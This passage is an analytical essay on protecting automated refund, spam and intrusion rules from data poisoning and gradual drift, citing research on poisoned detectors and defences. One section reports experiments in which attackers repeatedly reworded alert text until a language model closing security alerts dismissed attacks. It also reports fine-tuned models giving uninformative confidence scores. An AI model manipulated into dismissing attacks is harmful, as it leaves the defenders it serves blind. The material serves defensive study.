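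Linking also groups honest strangers. Fifty students who live in one residence might share a single £2,000 limit, and after four £500 refunds, any further refund would have to wait for a reviewer. The desk could exempt known residences, but fraudsters would then want addresses there.

A limit on the desk's total automatic refunds works without the desk having to identify linked accounts. If the limit is £10,000 a day, fraud through the rule cannot cost more than that in a day, however many accounts are used. But a fraudster who claims early could use up the whole allowance and send every honest customer who claims later that day to the review queue. Legitimate refunds from a busy sale could also use up the allowance.

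### Reviewing every new combination

The desk could also require review when a claim combines features that the desk has not seen together before, such as an established account and a new payment card. This would make stolen accounts less useful, but it would also send some honest customers to review when they change cards or move house.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) shows how common harmless new behaviour can be. In real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, signals for new or unusual behaviour fired 32,000 times a day. Staged attacks were hard to pick out because legitimate users also logged in to machines they had never used before.

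Software that learns to discount novelty because it is usually harmless can lose the protection that flagging novelty gives. Canale tested this in a simulated company, with a system that gives less weight to signals that fire often. When the company installed 300 new harmless programs a day, the system's detection rate for attacks by new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%. A fixed rule would still have sent every new program to a person, but 300 extra reviews a day might have exhausted the reviewers. A separate model that examined the program files detected 95% of these attacks, so a better test of new cases can be more useful than reviewing them all or learning to ignore them.

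### Limits on a model that closes alerts

Canale also measured the effect of fixed limits on a language model that closes security alerts. The experiment simulated a company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own infrastructure. Software combined weak signals into alerts and gave each alert a risk score between 0 and 1. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small Google model, then read each alert and could close it as harmless if the model's stated confidence was at least 0.7.

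In a two-day simulation with 73 scored attacks, the software raised alerts for 39. Canale counted any of these 39 attacks as lost if the model closed every alert about it. Under the stricter rule, the model could close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and the risk score was below 0.9.

| Who decides | False alarms a day | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts see every alert | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
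| Model, without the stricter rule | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
| Model, with the stricter rule | 7.3 | 11 of 39 |

The rule recovered six of the 17 lost attacks but added 4.6 false alarms a day. That increase is reasonable, since analysts still saw less than a quarter of the original false alarms. But the model still lost 11 detected attacks, which would be hard to accept. The result comes from one short run, and Canale acknowledges that the simulation is unusually favourable to detection because it records activity in every system.

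A confidence floor works only if the model's confidence varies with its evidence. The prompt in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* instructs the model to give confidence of 0.8 or more only when the evidence directly supports the verdict, and not to be swayed by how persuasive an argument is, but an instruction cannot guarantee that the model does this. Canale's fine-tuned models output 0.9 on every answer because every training example contained that number, so a floor of 0.9 blocked nothing. Canale suggests calculating confidence separately from the model's written answer and checking it against alerts kept out of training, but did not test this.

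The limit on risk proved more useful in Canale's complete system, which sent high-risk alerts and certain severe signals to analysts whatever the model's verdict. In three simulated periods, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts this way. The larger Gemini 4 model lost none of the other 25, although it lost four attacks when Canale repeated the test on three new periods. A small fine-tuned model used in its place lost 15 of the 25, so the fixed limits contained the damage from a bad model but did not eliminate it.

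The limits also could not help with attacks that raised no alert. The system detected 113 of 128 attacks of the types Canale had tuned its detection rules for, but only 14 of 81 attacks of other types.

The limits gave even less protection when attackers could influence the text in an alert, see the verdict and try again. Among attacks that flash-lite had not already dismissed, these attackers got 56% closed within eight attempts without the stricter rule and 30% with it. A company that tests a limit against a single attempt will therefore overestimate how much protection the limit gives.

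### Why a learned limit can move

Suppose the refunds desk replaces its £500 cap with a personal limit of twice a customer's average refund. After each refund, the software moves the average a tenth of the way towards the new amount. A fraudster's account starts with an average of £20 and a limit of £40. If the fraudster buys goods and honestly returns them for the highest amount allowed each time, the average rises by 10% with every return. After 27 returns, the limit is above the old £500 cap.

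The detector that Kloft and Laskov tested has the same weakness, because its boundary moves with the average of recent requests. When the attacker supplied all the new data, all 20 attacks they tested eventually got through, and none required replacing more than 35% of the original 250 training requests.

Adjusting a limit to the data can also make the system less useful after an attack. Nelson and colleagues tried this with SpamBayes, which uses two score thresholds to sort mail into legitimate, unsure and spam. Their attack raised the scores of both legitimate mail and spam, so they recalculated the thresholds from the training data. Legitimate mail no longer went to the spam folder, but even when attack emails made up only 1% of the training messages, the filter labelled almost all spam as unsure, so a user would have had to sort it by hand.

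Fixed limits can produce more false alarms as honest behaviour changes. When Canale set thresholds on one group of simulated periods and kept them fixed for seven others, each of the better systems exceeded its target of ten false alarms a day in two to four of the seven. At the refunds desk, a £500 cap will stop more honest customers as prices rise. The manager can raise the cap after checking why claims exceed it. But if software raises it whenever enough claims reach it, fraudsters can push it up by submitting those claims themselves.

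### Capping the influence of one source

The desk can also limit what an attacker teaches the rule by capping how much any single source can contribute to the training data. This influence cap would reduce the effect of mass feedback, like the false "not spam" reports to Gmail, unless the attackers could spread the reports over enough accounts.

In the earlier example, a segment had 300 requests and three rejections, and a fraudster needed 300 more harmless requests for it to skip review. Without a cap, one account could submit them all. If the desk counts at most two requests from each account, the fraudster needs 150 accounts, which cost £9,000 at £60 each. The cap may make the attack unprofitable, though still possible.

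Kloft and Laskov's results show how splitting an attack across sources weakens such a cap. If their detector accepted no more than 2% of its new data from any source, one source could barely move the average. Five sources could together supply 10%, which Kloft and Laskov calculate is enough for five of the 20 attacks. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates how many harmless-looking examples an attacker needs to defeat three other kinds of detector, and checks the estimates against simulated attacks. A company could use estimates like these to set a cap, but would still have to guess how many sources an attacker controls.

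Kloft and Laskov consider limits on traffic insufficient on their own, so they combine them with the false-alarm check described earlier, which restores a safe version and pauses learning when the false-alarm rate passes a threshold. The software can estimate this rate by holding new training data for a period, such as 24 hours, before learning from it. In their tests, a threshold of 0.5% was practical.

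Both measures disadvantage honest users. The cap gives a loyal customer's long history little weight, and segments with few customers take longer to qualify for automatic approval. The false-alarm check may stop the rule from learning when honest behaviour changes suddenly, which is when the rule most needs updating. An attacker could also send junk to trigger the check.

### Rejecting examples that make the model worse

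Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called reject on negative impact, which tests each new message before the filter learns from it. The software trains one filter on 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one, then compares their errors on 50 other messages. It repeats the test with five random samples and leaves the new message out of the training data if it makes the results much worse on average.

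The test used 120 ordinary spam messages and seven versions of the attack that fills emails with dictionary words. Each attack email caused the filter to misclassify an average of at least 6.8 more legitimate messages out of 50. The most harmful ordinary spam message caused 4.4 more errors. A threshold between those values caught every attack email and rejected no ordinary spam.

The defence failed against the narrower attack on one particular message. That message had not arrived yet, so the attack emails targeting it did not noticeably harm the messages used for the test. Attackers can also design examples to pass known filters, for instance by placing poisoned examples close together so that none stands out as unusual.

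At the refunds desk, this defence would do little against a fraudster who adds harmless requests to dilute a segment's rejections. Each request is genuine and reviewers label it correctly, so none worsens the measured results. The desk might even discard a useful correction, such as a reviewer's first rejection of a kind of fraud that the log has always recorded as approved, because learning from it would make the rule disagree with the old labels and appear less accurate. Testing every example separately also takes computing time and delays learning.

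### Estimates that extreme values cannot easily move

Another approach keeps suspicious data but reduces its effect. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) applied it to a detector for sudden floods of traffic on a computer network. The original detector learned which patterns explained most of the variation in past traffic, then flagged traffic that didn't fit them. An attacker planning to flood a particular route could first send irregular bursts of extra traffic, called chaff, along it. The detector would then learn that large swings on that route were normal.

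ANTIDOTE, the replacement, measures variation with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median. For refunds of £18, £19, £20, £21 and £22, the median is £20 and the median absolute deviation is £1. If the £22 refund is £400 instead, the mean rises from £20 to £95.60, but the median and the median absolute deviation stay the same. ANTIDOTE also changes the alarm threshold to suit data in which large deviations are more common.

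*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) reports tests with traffic from Abilene, an American research network. Moderate amounts of chaff made the original detector little better than guessing. ANTIDOTE performed only slightly worse with 10% chaff than with none. Without an attack, the two detectors performed about equally well.

Network operators retrain these detectors regularly, so Nelson also simulated attackers who increased the chaff every week. Nelson found that gradual poisoning could eventually do as much damage as a large, sudden attack while barely increasing weekly traffic. When the chaff grew by 5% or 15% a week, the original detector missed many more attacks within a few weeks. Slower growth took many weeks but was harder to notice.

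A median resists extreme values only while they are a minority. If three of the five refunds are £400, the median becomes £400. This matters most in small segments, where an attacker might be able to supply more than half of the data. The same resistance also makes the rule slower to adapt to honest changes in refunds. If a tenth of customers start returning a new £300 product, the median may hardly move, so their refunds will keep going to reviewers.

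### Fixed tests and gradual release

Before a new version of the rule goes live, the desk can test it on a fixed set of requests that investigators have already confirmed as fraudulent or legitimate. This extends the idea behind REFINE's recall gate to cases that new data cannot replace. An attacker who poisons this month's log cannot change the old cases, but can target a kind of fraud that the set doesn't include. The desk therefore has to keep adding cases, and investigators have to check each one.

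The desk can also run the new rule alongside the old one without letting it approve anything. If the new rule would approve 300 of the month's 10,000 requests that the old one would not, people can examine only those 300. Comparing each version only with the previous one could miss gradual poisoning. A limit that rises by 5% a week more than triples in 24 weeks, though no weekly comparison shows a large change. The desk should also compare new versions with an older version it trusts.

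If the new rule passes, the desk can apply it to 5% of requests before using it everywhere. A bad rule that would have let through 40 extra frauds a month then lets through about two. This limits the damage, but two frauds are easy to miss, so a short trial without problems is weak evidence that the rule is safe. If the rule is an improvement, the trial also delays honest customers it would have approved.

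### Exceptions that expire

An expiry date limits how long a mistaken override can do harm. Microsoft's Tenant Allow/Block List lets an organisation's administrators make exceptions to its email filter. According to the documentation, an exception for a sender, file or web link expires by default 30 days after the filter itself classifies the item as clean. An administrator can instead choose a fixed expiry date up to 30 days after creating the exception. Exceptions for spoofed senders, whose mail carries a forged or unverified address, never expire.

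The default period has changed. In 2024, Microsoft announced that exceptions would be removed 45 days after they were last used. In its example, the filter classified an item as clean on 30 July, so the exception was last used on 29 July and was removed on 12 September. An earlier Microsoft scheme extended an exception's expiry date, by a month in one example, if the filter had not yet learned to allow the item.

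These defaults mostly remove exceptions that the organisation no longer needs. An exception stays in force as long as the filter classifies the sender as malicious, which is when a mistaken exception does the most harm. Once the filter has learned to accept the sender, removing the exception does not stop the mail. A fixed expiry date would end a mistaken exception even if the filter never reclassified the sender, but it could also block an honest supplier's invoices until somebody renewed the exception. Administrators who renew many harmless exceptions may start approving them by habit.

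Microsoft also limits which exceptions administrators can create. To allow mail that the filter classifies as malware or high-confidence phishing, they must submit it to Microsoft and state that they have confirmed it is clean. The message must still pass any filters that the exception does not cover. But an exception for a submitted link also covers longer addresses that begin with that link, so it can allow pages the administrator never checked.

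The refunds desk could make each segment's exemption from review expire after three months. Reviewers would then examine all the segment's requests for a month before it could qualify again. For the segment with 4,000 small claims, this would cost £8,000 and delay every honest claimant that month. The month of review would reveal any large rise in fraud, but it would not correct the original mistake. If fraud stayed at 1% and reviewers still recognised only a quarter of it, they would again approve 99.75% of the claims, and the segment would qualify to skip review for another three months.
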